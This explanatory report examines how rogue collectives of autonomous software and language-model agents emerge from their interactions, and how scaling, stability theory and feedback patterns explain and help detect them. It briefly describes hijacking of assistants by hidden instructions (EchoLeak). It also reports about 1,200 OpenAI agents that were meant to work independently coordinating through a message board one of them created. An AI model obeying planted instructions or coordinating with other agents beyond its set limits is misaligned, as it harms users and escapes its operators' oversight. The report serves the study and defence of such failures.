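# Rogue agents that emerge from interactions among autonomous software components, and how to detect them

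## What counts as a rogue agent, and what it means for one to emerge

A rogue agent is a program that chooses its own actions and acts against the purpose or limits of the system it belongs to. Often the cause lies inside one program, such as a bug or a badly chosen goal. But programs can also cause harm together when each works as its designer intended, without anyone planning the result or any single program directing it. Researchers who built self-managing computer systems in the early 2000s worried about this. The worry has returned with agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, because these agents can now run commands on real machines and write messages to one another.

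### Agents and autonomic systems

A component is any part of a computer system with a definite job, such as a database, a server or a program that spreads traffic over several servers. Most components only respond to requests. A conventional web service, for example, answers every valid request it receives. An agent is a component that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions toward a goal. It may refuse a request that conflicts with that goal, and it may send requests unprompted. It can choose its actions by any method, such as a fixed rule, numerical optimisation or a language model.

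The older kind of agent came out of IBM's programme in autonomic computing, in which the components of a computer system configure, repair, tune and protect themselves under policies that people set. In a manifesto published in October 2001, IBM called the complexity of software the main obstacle to progress in its industry and proposed autonomic computing as the remedy. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, had introduced the term in a speech that March. He took it from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

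Most later work follows the design that IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. Each resource has a manager program that repeatedly monitors the resource and its surroundings, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, which can hold the policies, past measurements and a model of how the resource behaves.

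*A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) tested the idea in a small data centre called Unity. Its three servers ran two applications: a simulated electronic trading platform, whose customers want fast answers, and a long batch job that can use any leftover capacity. Each application had its own manager. The platform's manager measured demand and response time, and used a performance model to estimate how fast the platform would respond with one, two or three servers. It converted each estimate into a value, using a scale that the administrators had written, and sent the values to another agent, the resource arbiter. The arbiter then reassigned the servers between the applications to give the highest total value.

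Such a system reaches decisions that no person makes. Fast responses from the trading platform were worth up to 1,000 points, but their value fell steeply to zero at around 30 milliseconds. The batch job was worth 200 points with one server, 300 with two and 350 with three. While demand was low, the platform did well on one server, so the best division gave the other two to the batch job, for a total of nearly 1,300 points. When demand rose and the platform needed a second server, the arbiter gave it one. Later, demand rose so far that even three servers could not keep the platform fast. Its value was then zero under every division, so the arbiter gave all three servers to the batch job.

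That last step follows directly from the values the administrators had entered. If those values expressed what the administrators wanted, the arbiter did its job. A customer of the trading platform would probably still call the step a failure, since the platform lost its servers when most people wanted to use it.

Kephart and Chess expected some such systems to be harder to follow. They observed that as systems become more interconnected, architects are less able to anticipate the interactions among components and must leave them to be handled while the system runs. Self-management was supposed to relieve this difficulty, but it also adds to it, because the components now adapt, largely to one another. Kephart and Chess warned that agents learning in such a setting are not guaranteed to settle down, and that the whole system may oscillate even when nothing outside it changes. They also thought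 it virtually impossible to build a test system with the size and complexity of a real one. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) states the concern about learning more sharply, saying that when one agent learns, it changes the conditions under which every other agent is learning.

The Unity team kept the problem small by allowing agents to communicate only through declared interfaces, so the designers could specify every interaction in terms of those interfaces. The rule is a good one, but it governs only messages. The two application managers could affect each other without exchanging messages, because a server assigned to one application was unavailable to the other.

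### Three senses of "rogue agent"

Writers on AI agents use the phrase "rogue agent" for at least three different things, which call for different remedies.

In its mildest sense, a rogue agent is a faulty or confused one. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) studies this with a detective game for language-model agents. In one version, each agent knows a few facts about a culprit and can share a fact, skip its turn or accuse a suspect. An accusation ends the game for everybody, so an agent that accuses on too little information loses the game for the whole group. It can do this without any hostile goal, just because it is uncertain what to do next. The remedy is to notice the confusion before the agent makes the accusation.

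A hijacked agent is different because an attacker supplies its goal. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued one for AI agents in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first and gives the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made AI assistants leak data. The danger is older than language models. Kephart and Chess had already suggested that computer security might need a new subfield to prevent the "fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements", a phrase that fairly describes what hidden instructions do to an assistant today. Defending against hijacking mostly means controlling what outsiders can feed to an agent and what the agent can do with it.

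The OWASP list also has an entry called "Rogue Agents", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues connect with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The boundary between the two entries is less clear than it looks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes rogue agents in one line as "compromised or misaligned" agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. "Compromised" again implies an attacker, and "maliciously" implies a motive.

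The remaining sense is the rogue collective, a group of agents whose joint behaviour is rogue though no designer or outside attacker organised it. If a criminal takes over a thousand agents and directs them, they are hijacked agents rather than a rogue collective, because the organisation did not come from the agents themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related risk called "emergent agency", in which combining systems that are innocuous separately gives rise to new goals or capabilities. "Rogue collective" is a somewhat wider term, because a group can do harm without having anything we would call a goal of its own, as when programs interfere with each other and bring down a service.

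This report is mainly about rogue collectives, though a single faulty agent can start one. An agent that misreads its task may post a false report or open a channel its designers did not foresee. Other agents, each following its own instructions, may then act on what they find there. In the largest known case, in 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found one another on a message board that one agent had created, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports.

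All three senses fit the definition at the start of this section, which mentions actions, purposes and limits but not motives. Leaving motives out is practical, because a data centre operator can measure what a program does and how much it consumes, but not what it intends. The operator's immediate task is also much the same whether a flood of requests comes from a bug, an attacker or a badly chosen goal. The operator has to stop the flood and can diagnose the cause afterwards. A definition that required malice would also exclude the confused detective and most of the older failures in autonomic systems, where the idea of malice makes no sense.

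But a definition based on behaviour needs a standard to judge the behaviour against, and the written policy is an imperfect one. Kephart and Chess pointed out that self-management magnifies the consequences of any error people make when they specify goals, and that such errors are very hard to trace. Suppose the administrators of Unity had wanted the trading platform to stay online above all else but had forgotten to give a slow platform any value. The arbiter would then have followed its policy exactly and worked against the purpose of the system. That counts as rogue behaviour under the definition used here, and the fault lies with the people who wrote the policy.

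### Emergent, or merely unexpected

Emergence occurs when a whole behaves in a way that none of its parts does alone and that is hard to predict from them. Mogul uses the word in nearly this way for software in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. The standard example is from physics, where a gas has a temperature but a single atom has only a velocity. Philosophers call behaviour resultant, rather than emergent, when it follows straightforwardly from the parts. A truck's weight is resultant because it is the sum of the weights of its parts.

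Software failures may not deserve to be called emergent. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who works on proving that systems are safe, suspects in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk from about 2013, that "emergence" in this field is "more glitter than substance", because what counts as emergent depends on what we know. For example, traffic jams look emergent if our model of a driver contains only a preferred speed. If we add the rule that in heavy traffic a fast car cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake, the jams follow from the model. On this view, a quality is emergent until somebody learns to explain it and resultant from then on, so calling a failure emergent means that we don't yet know how to explain it.

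When a complex system fails in a way that nobody predicted from its components or design, Rushby thinks the failure is probably just unexpected rather than emergent. But he adds that in sufficiently complicated systems, it may be useful to treat such failures as different in kind from ordinary ones.

Rushby's account of how a system can fail when every component has passed its tests shows why this is useful. One possibility is that the engineers verified every property on their list but the list omitted the one that mattered, which may have been hard even to state in terms of the components. In an example Rushby borrows from Black and Koopman, "no collision" is an obvious safety goal for a self-driving car, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering taken separately.

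The other possibility is an interaction that nobody considered, and it can be written down compactly. Let A, B and C be components, let ∥ mean "running together with" and let ⊢ mean "guarantees". The engineers have verified two combinations:

A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q

They then connect all three. Some behaviour of C, one that has no bearing on Q, disturbs the exchange between A and B, and the guarantee of P is gone:

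A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

A and B still behave correctly, and so does C as far as Q is concerned. An engineer who removes the components and retests them, singly or in the original pairs, will find nothing wrong. Rushby gives this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

This seems enough to justify a separate category, even if emergence is relative to knowledge. An ordinary fault can be found by testing the part that contains it, but the failures Rushby describes aren't located in any one part, so detecting them requires watching the whole system while it runs. For such failures to count as emergent, the designers need only have lacked the explanation when they needed it, as people who run large systems usually do.

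### Two test cases

A program with a memory leak might fail to release two megabytes of memory after each job. After 4,000 jobs it holds eight gigabytes, and other programs on the same machine slow down or crash. This behaviour is not emergent, even though it harms other programs and may surprise the people who depend on the machine, because the program's memory use climbs in the same way when it runs alone on a test machine. If the program is an agent, it is a rogue agent of the faulty sort, and a programmer can repair it without knowing anything about the other programs.

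Now suppose that other programs resend their requests when the leaking one slows down, and that the repeated requests make it leak faster. The leak is still an ordinary fault, but the surge of requests it set off is emergent because it doesn't exist in any single program.

Two controllers may conflict even when neither contains a fault. Kephart describes a database that must answer a given number of queries per minute and complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its software tunes the queries and determines that they need 25% more bandwidth and 10% more memory. Another part plans the backup and determines that it must start immediately and run at high priority until it is done. Both are right, but Kephart notes that the software can hardly determine whether the two plans conflict, because it expresses them in different terms and may have made them at different times.

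Suppose the tuner and the backup planner conflict over a disk that can deliver 100 units of bandwidth. The tuner now claims 75 for queries, which had been using 60, and the backup takes 50, for a total of 125. Queries slow down, so the tuner claims more. The backup falls behind, so the planner raises the backup's priority again. In Rushby's notation, the disk is A, the tuner B and the backup planner C. A and B alone would have met the target for queries, and A and C alone would have met the backup deadline, but with all three together the database may miss both. The tuner and the planner form a small rogue collective, but a search for a single rogue agent would find nothing because neither has exceeded any limit set for it.

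The fight between the two controllers clearly meets the first half of the definition of emergence, since neither controller contains it alone. The second half, "hard to predict", is more debatable. An engineer who had both designs and knew that the controllers share a disk could foresee the conflict in a few minutes. But different teams may well have written the controllers, and somebody would first have to think of comparing these two designs.

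## How the number of interactions grows with the number of components

An engineer with two controllers on one disk has one pair to compare. A third controller adds two more pairs, a fourth adds three, and the hundredth adds 99. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of controllers, and at some point people start leaving some pairs unchecked.

### Pairs, groups and joint states

In a system of n agents, each agent can act on n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible directed links. This is the right count when influence may run one way only, as when one agent reads a file that another has written. Two controllers in conflict over a disk affect each other, so counting directed links counts their conflict twice. Halving the total gives the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

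Checking every pair would still miss Rushby's case of three components that fail only together. Any group of two or more agents might misbehave, and n agents form 2ⁿ − n − 1 such groups. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, but one of these is empty and n contain a single agent.

Whether a group behaves well may also depend on what its members are doing. If each agent can be in any of k states, a system of n agents has kⁿ joint states. The table uses k = 3, for agents that are idle, working or waiting. Its last column corresponds to the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents of 2026.

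| What is counted | Formula | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 | 719,400 |
| Directed links | n(n − 1) | 90 | 9,900 | 1,438,800 |
| Groups of two or more | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 1,013 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10³⁶¹ |
| Joint states (k = 3) | 3ⁿ | 59,049 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁵⁷² |

A team with good tools could check all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents. But testing every possible group, at one test per second, would take 12 days for 20 agents, 34 years for 30 and about 35,000 years for 40. With more than a few dozen agents, nobody can test every combination to show that none misbehaves.

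### Topologies and shared media

Designers usually limit which agents can talk to each other. The shape of the resulting interaction graph is called its topology. A full mesh links every pair, so 1,200 agents need 719,400 links. A star makes one agent the hub and links every other agent only to it, which takes 1,199 links. A tree also takes 1,199, because every agent except the one at the top has exactly one link upward.

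Stars and trees differ in how far messages travel and how much communication a failure disrupts. In a star, any two agents are at most two links apart, but all communication stops if the hub fails. In a tree where each agent supervises ten others, four levels hold 1,111 agents, and a message between two agents at the bottom may have to cross six links. A broken link in the tree cuts off only the branch below it. In a full mesh, one broken link has little effect, but an operator who wants to separate two groups of agents must cut many links.

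The hub of a star network receives every message and can withhold any of them. A shared medium needs about as many links, one from each agent to the store, but usually has no such check. Any agent with access can read what another agent writes. With 1,200 agents, 1,200 links are therefore enough to make all 1,438,800 directed influences possible, each in two steps.

Limiting direct links therefore does not isolate agents. Agents that are forbidden to message each other may still share a file store, a task queue or a log. The shared medium does not have to hold text, as with the servers in the Unity data centre. To find out whether two agents are separate, an engineer has to list everything that one can change and the other can detect. That list is longer and harder to complete than a list of message channels.

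### What the counts leave out

The numbers in the table are upper limits. Suppose each of 1,200 agents regularly deals with four others. The system uses 2,400 links, a third of one per cent of the possible pairs. If another 1,200 agents join and behave in the same way, the number of links only doubles, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. Ecologists call the share of possible links that exist the connectance, and the answer to most disputes about size and stability depends on it.

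The counts also leave out what a link does. Take the query tuner and the backup planner again, and suppose each would drift back to its normal claim on the disk if left alone. For every extra unit the planner claims, the tuner adds p units of its own, and for every extra unit the tuner claims, the planner adds q. In the simplest model, where both drift back at the same rate, a small disturbance dies out if p × q is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The same single pair settles down when p and q are both 0.8, which gives a product of 0.64, but when both are 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the claims climb until the disk is full or somebody intervenes.

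If the planner instead claims less when the tuner claims more, q is negative and so is the product. In this model, the disturbance then dies out however strongly the two react. The number of pairs therefore doesn't determine whether a system is stable, since a single pair can destabilize it and a thousand pairs of the right kind may do no harm. Any result that links a system's growth to instability has to assume something about how its components affect each other.

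### The Universal Scalability Law

Doubling the number of processors seldom doubles the work done, and Amdahl's law gives a reason. A share a of every job cannot be split up, so that part takes as long on many processors as on one. If a is 0.03, no number of processors can finish the job more than about 33 times faster than a single processor. Under Amdahl's law, extra processors help less and less, but they never slow the job down.

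The Universal Scalability Law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther introduced in 1993, adds a cost that can make them do damage:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the throughput of N components divided by the throughput of one. The term with a represents contention, the time components spend queuing for something that only one can use at a time. The term with b represents coherency, the work of keeping the components' separate copies of data consistent. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives the b term by counting pairs of components. If every component must exchange data with every other, there are N(N − 1)/2 exchanges, and b includes the factor of 1/2.

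Throughput peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b). With a = 0.03 and b = 0.0001, the peak comes at about 98 components:

| Components | Throughput (one component = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 18.4 |
| 98 | 20.2 |
| 200 | 18.3 |
| 1,200 | 6.6 |

Beyond the peak, each added component lowers the total work done. With 1,200 components, the system does about as much work as eight would. None of the 1,200 is faulty, and each would work at full speed if it ran alone on the machine.

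The pairwise slowdown can arise even when components exchange no messages. Gunther proves that his law also describes the worst case of a queue in which all components request service from one server at the same moment and each additional request in the queue slows the service. One of his examples is a computer short of memory. As more programs run, the computer spends more of its time moving their data to and from the disk, until it does less useful work than it did with fewer programs. The programs slow each other down because they share memory, even if they never communicate.

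Engineers have to fit a and b to measured throughput, which limits what the law can predict. In the example above, the pairwise term makes up less than one per cent of the denominator at ten components. A team that measured its system only at that size would probably conclude that b is zero and expect throughput to keep rising. The law also assumes that every component exchanges data with every other. If each component exchanges data with only a fixed number of others, the pairwise overhead per component stops growing, and the peak disappears.

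According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), hardly anyone except Gunther has studied what happens when a system grows past the size at which throughput peaks. Operators have little reason to run a system that large, because they can remove components when throughput falls. Behavior past the peak matters more when software decides how many components to run, because a controller that responded to falling throughput by starting more components would reduce throughput further.

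### May's stability condition

The other result concerns whether a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied this question mathematically for communities of many interacting species. His work suggested that communities with more species were less stable, contrary to what most ecologists then believed. Because the mathematics doesn't depend on anything specific to animals, people have applied it to many kinds of network.

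May started with n components at rest. Each one is self-damping: if something disturbs it, it returns to rest by itself, at a rate that May set to 1. He then linked components at random. A share C of the possible links exists, each link is as likely to push its target up as down, and the pushes have a typical strength s. For large n, the system is almost certainly stable if

s × √(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1.

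Each component receives pushes from about nC others. These pushes have random signs, so many cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than the pull back to rest. With s = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the limit is 40 components. If 1,200 agents all affect one another, s has to stay below 0.029.

But n appears in the condition only together with C, and nC is roughly the number of partners each component has. If every agent interacts with ten others, nC stays at 10 and the limit on s stays at 0.32, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. By this condition, growth is dangerous when each new agent interacts with a fixed share of the existing ones, as happens when all agents read a shared medium.

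The arrangement of the links also affects stability. Practically none of the 12-species communities May considered, with 15% of the possible links, are stable when the links are placed at random, but 35% are stable when the same number of links connects species only within three separate blocks of four.

When a system loses stability in May's sense, small disturbances grow, which is not necessarily disastrous. The system may then settle into a different state, lose some of its members or oscillate, as Kephart and Chess feared.

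### Objections to May's condition

Ecologists have argued about the result for fifty years, mostly because real food webs are not random. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) adapts May's condition to links that come in particular kinds of pairs. A predator and its prey affect each other with opposite signs, since more prey means more predators and more predators mean less prey. If all pairs are like this, the 1 on the right side of May's condition becomes about 2.75, and the limit of 40 components in the example above rises to about 300. If the two effects in each pair always have the same sign, with helpful and harmful pairs mixed at random, the 1 becomes 0.61 and the limit falls to about 15.

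Allesina and Tang checked their formulas by generating 1,000 random systems at each size and finding the largest size at which at least half were stable. For one choice of interaction strength and connectance, that size was 482 species for predators and prey, 72 for random links and 23 when all the species helped one another. Arranging the predators and prey according to two standard models of real food webs lowered that size from 482 to 417 in one model and 202 in the other, although ecologists had expected realistic structure to help.

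Their criteria hold for any system of differential equations at equilibrium, so they apply to software if such equations describe it. A client and a rate limiter (a program that refuses excessive requests) behave like predator and prey, since more requests bring more refusals, and refusals bring fewer requests. If the client instead retries immediately after each refusal, requests and refusals increase each other, and the interaction becomes destabilizing even though the interaction graph stays the same.

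The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a version of the condition for unevenly distributed links, in which unevenness makes a system less stable. For example, suppose n agents form a star, with one hub linked to each of the others and no other links. If the hub and each of the other agents reinforce each other with strength s, the system is stable only while s × √(n − 1) is below 1. For 1,200 agents, s must stay below 0.029, the same limit as in May's fully linked system, although the star has only 1,199 links.

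May also gave every component the same self-damping. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) drops this assumption. Thorne's simplest test averages the two effects within each pair, keeping their signs. If these averages, taken together, are weaker than the weakest self-damping in the system, the system is stable. Effects of +5 and −5 average to zero, so even very strong interactions can be harmless when they balance. A single component with weak self-damping can make the whole system fail the test, though the system may still be stable. Thorne does not think this refutes May, whose result he reads as describing how systems without structure typically fail. He thinks the better question is which structures let a system stay stable as it grows.

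Another criticism of May's condition is that real systems may never settle at an equilibrium. *From Network Structure to Dynamics and Back Again* (2008) describes an analysis of networks whose members keep fluctuating. These networks became less robust as their size, connectance and interaction strength increased, in quantitative agreement with May's formula. When two such networks of equal size were joined at the same connectance, the fluctuations reduced the combined network to the size of one of the originals.

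Field data give May's result less support. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) reports that complexity and stability were unrelated in the real ecosystems it examined. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* reports that other studies have found both positive and negative correlations between diversity and stability. Living ecosystems are a biased sample, though, because the unstable ones have had time to collapse. A newly installed group of software agents has not gone through that selection, so May's random system might describe it better than it describes a living ecosystem.

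An engineer still cannot use the condition to calculate how many agents are safe, because that would require measured strengths and signs for the links, including those that run through shared media. But the engineer can use it to identify changes to be wary of: more partners per agent, stronger reactions, reactions that reinforce each other, and many links meeting in one place.

### Evidence from systems of agents

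Both results suggest that agents may do better with fewer connections. Jacyno, Bullock and colleagues (2013), in *Self-organising agent communities for autonomic resource management*, found this in a model of an autonomic system where some components consume services, others provide them, demand keeps changing, and no central manager assigns anything. The system was more efficient when each component had only limited knowledge of its peers than when all could share information freely. With limited knowledge, the components formed communities and information circulated within each one, which kept the system steady enough to avoid needless reconfiguration but still able to adapt when demand changed.

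The communities resemble May's blocks, except that nobody designed them. In the thesis behind this work, *Self-organising Agent Communities for Autonomic Computing*, Jacyno (2010) attributes their formation to positive feedback and their stabilisation to negative feedback. This process helped the system, but the same general kind of process could produce a rogue collective. The model measured efficiency, and a group of agents can be efficient at something its operators do not want.

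The most systematic evidence on language-model agents comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT that grew in later revisions. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent hands out the work and reviews the results, so the links between agents form a star. A decentralised team is a full mesh whose members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

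Kim and colleagues ran these five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a team could use no more tokens than a single agent. The table shows averages over the whole study. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

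| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

On average, the teams that communicated used 3.5 to 6 times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks, but results varied widely by type of task. A centralised team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately and combine what they find. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

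To describe how turns grow with the number of agents n, the study fits the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

If the exponent were 1, turns would grow in proportion to the number of agents, and if it were 2, they would grow about as fast as the number of pairs. At 1.724, doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues attribute the exponent to the growing number of possible pairs and to limits on how much agents can exchange, which slow that growth. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

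The formula deserves some caution because it rests on averages for whole arrangements, and the number of turns varies a good deal within each. The decentralised team used slightly fewer turns than the centralised one, although a full mesh is supposed to need more. But a mesh of three agents and a star of three agents around an orchestrator both have three links, so at that size the study cannot show the difference in link count that matters most at 1,200 agents. Its experiments on team size stop at nine agents. One of the two models tested did best with seven, and the other gained little beyond five.

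The error amplification figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. They failed on 63% of tasks, against 53% for a single agent, a ratio of about 1.2. Agents in an independent team never communicate, so the 17.2 reflects the lack of anyone to catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, not agents misleading one another. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measures of coordination, error amplification no longer had a significant effect on success by itself. The order of the arrangements is still informative, with the lowest figure for the team in which an orchestrator reviews all the work.

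The study's less prominent results on coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, bear more directly on emergence. A single agent cannot have these failures. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Hybrid teams combine two ways of coordinating, and their failure rate is more than twice the other two rates combined. This fits Rushby's picture of a connection that disrupts an arrangement that worked without it.

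*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams that develop applications. The tokens used per agent fall as the first agents join, reach their lowest point at about eight agents and then rise again. The title alludes to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, whose best-known rule is that adding people to a late project makes it later. Gunther compares his pairwise term to the same rule.

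These teams had between one and about a dozen members, and were assigned a shared task and the links between members. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups would specialise and form hierarchies on their own, or would be overwhelmed by the volume of messages.

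## How simple components produce harmful behaviour without a commander

The language models in Kim and colleagues' teams could reason about their task and discuss it, but a group can behave harmfully without either ability. Programs that each follow one fixed rule, such as "use the less busy server" or "try again if no answer comes", can bring down a service that has enough capacity for all of them.

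### Kinds of emergent misbehaviour

In 2006 Mogul called for research into what such failures have in common, so that engineers could anticipate and diagnose them. He proposed sorting emergent misbehaviour into classes, including thrashing, livelock, unwanted synchronisation and unwanted oscillation. The table also lists deadlock and abrupt phase changes, which occur in the same kinds of system.

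| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | Switching between jobs takes up the time meant for doing them | Programs short of memory keep pushing one another's data out to disk |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Independent actions fall into step | Hundreds of programs contact one server in the same second |
| Unwanted oscillation | A quantity swings around the value it should hold | Jobs crowd onto one server, then all onto the other |
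| Livelock | Everybody stays busy and nobody makes progress | Two robots meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside to the same side |
| Deadlock | Everybody waits for somebody else | Two programs each hold a file that the other needs |
| Phase change | A small change in size or load produces a different kind of behaviour | One more router brings all the others into step |

One pattern can also lead to another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a controller that ends a deadlock by changing which robot waits for which. If that change causes a second deadlock, and ending the second restores the original arrangement, the robots oscillate between the two deadlocks.

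Mogul also listed typical causes, including massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration and unexpected load. In *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of student reviews from Brown University, Gomez (2009) objects that such failures are ordinary bugs, because software, unlike an ant colony, generally has an author who sees the whole system. But internet routers and the clients of a cloud service have many owners, none of whom sees the whole system.

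Rushby (2013) notes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that Mogul's examples mostly concern lost performance and fairness rather than outright failure. Lost performance can still be serious, since a service that answers every request a minute late is useless to most of its users.

### Delayed information

Suppose 100 agents use two identical servers, A and B, and each server can handle 60 of them. Once a minute, a monitor publishes the number of agents on each server, and every agent then moves to the less loaded one. If the first report gives 51 for A and 49 for B, all the agents on A move to B, which now has 100. The next report gives 0 for A and 100 for B, so everyone moves to A. From then on, all 100 agents switch servers every minute, overloading the one they move to.

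Each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. The servers have room for 120 agents and there are only 100, yet at any moment 40 agents are on a server that cannot handle them. The average load on each server is 50, so hourly averages alone would not reveal the overload.

The swings shrink if agents move less readily. Suppose only a tenth of the agents on the busier server move after each report. From 60 and 40, the numbers go to 54 and 46, then to 49 and 51, and then alternate between those two splits. Neither server exceeds its limit. Engineers call this damping, and it also slows the response to real imbalances. If all 100 agents had started on A, it would take five reports to bring A below 60.

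In the 1980s Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied groups like this under the name of computational ecologies: communities of programs that compete for resources with no central control and with incomplete, outdated knowledge. Their model, which *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* restates, doesn't require the agents to move at the same moment. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random times, at an average rate α. If f(t) is the share of agents on server A at time t, then for a large group

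df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

Here τ is the delay, the age of the information the agents use, and ρ is the probability that an agent chooses A when A's share in that information is f(t − τ). A's share rises when more of the reconsidering agents choose A than were already using it.

With two identical servers, the share comes to rest at one half. Whether it stays there depends on how sharply agents respond to a difference. Let β be the steepness of ρ at that point: when the report puts one percentage point more of the agents on A, the share of reconsidering agents who choose A falls by β points. If β is 1 or less, a small disturbance dies out however old the information is. If β is above 1, a standard stability calculation gives the longest delay at which it still dies out:

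ατ = arccos(−1/β) / √(β² − 1)

For agents that reconsider once a minute on average, this works out as follows.

| Steepness β | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 123 seconds |
| 2 | 73 seconds |
| 5 | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 10 seconds |

Beyond this limit the group oscillates, at first with a period between two and four times the delay. Agents that respond more precisely to differences in load have a larger β, so they need fresher information to stay stable. Because the formula contains only the product of α and τ, agents that reconsider twice as often can tolerate only half the delay. An engineer who tries to stop the oscillation by making agents reconsider more often or respond more precisely will make it worse, unless the reports also become fresher.

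In this version of the model, agents only avoid each other, and the swings are regular. If agents also benefit from some sharing, the swings can become chaotic, meaning irregular and practically unpredictable because tiny differences keep growing. For example, a server may answer faster when other agents have just requested the same data, because the data is still in memory, until crowding outweighs the gain. Agents then prefer A up to a certain load and avoid it above that load. With a long enough delay, the share of agents on A can fluctuate without ever repeating.

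*Beliefs and Cooperation* finds that stability also depends on delay when agents decide whether to contribute to a common good. If the agents have what the paper calls opportunistic expectations, long delays combined with low uncertainty make the equilibrium unstable. More uncertainty or more diversity among the agents makes it stable again. In a simulated group of ten agents, the swings were not purely regular because chance matters in such a small group. Operators of a small system may therefore find it hard to tell instability from ordinary fluctuation.

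Hogg and Huberman's own solution was to diversify the agents by letting them switch among strategies that used information of different ages, always looking for a better one. In an example from *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, 99% of the agents start with the same one of 100 available strategies. The load swings for a while and then settles, presumably because agents acting on reports of different ages no longer all move together.

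*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) suggests a more unusual remedy, which is to misinform agents selectively. In terms of the model, giving some agents false figures makes the group's response less steep, much as uncertainty does. The method works only if agents believe the figures they receive, and an operator who relies on it can no longer use those figures to monitor the system.

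### Unwanted synchronisation

Two pendulum clocks on the same wall end up swinging in step because each slightly shakes the other through the wall. Routers, the machines that pass traffic along a network, can also synchronise. *Advanced Computer Networks*, a set of lecture slides, describes a test in which experimenters sent 1,000 short messages between Berkeley and MIT, one per second, and found that messages were lost at regular intervals. The suspected cause was routers all sending one another updates at the same time.

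In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) showed by simulation and analysis how routers can synchronize their updates without being told to. Each router sends its neighbours an update about every 30 seconds, and the routers start at different moments. A router restarts its timer only after it finishes sending and reading updates, so an update from a neighbour can delay its own next one.

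Suppose each update takes 0.1 seconds of work. A router that sends its update while the others are quiet is busy for 0.1 seconds, then restarts its 30-second timer, so its full cycle lasts 30.1 seconds. If two routers' updates happen to overlap, each router processes both its own update and the other's. Both are then busy for about 0.2 seconds, finish together and restart their timers together. Thirty seconds later they send at the same moment again, and the overlap repeats in every later cycle.

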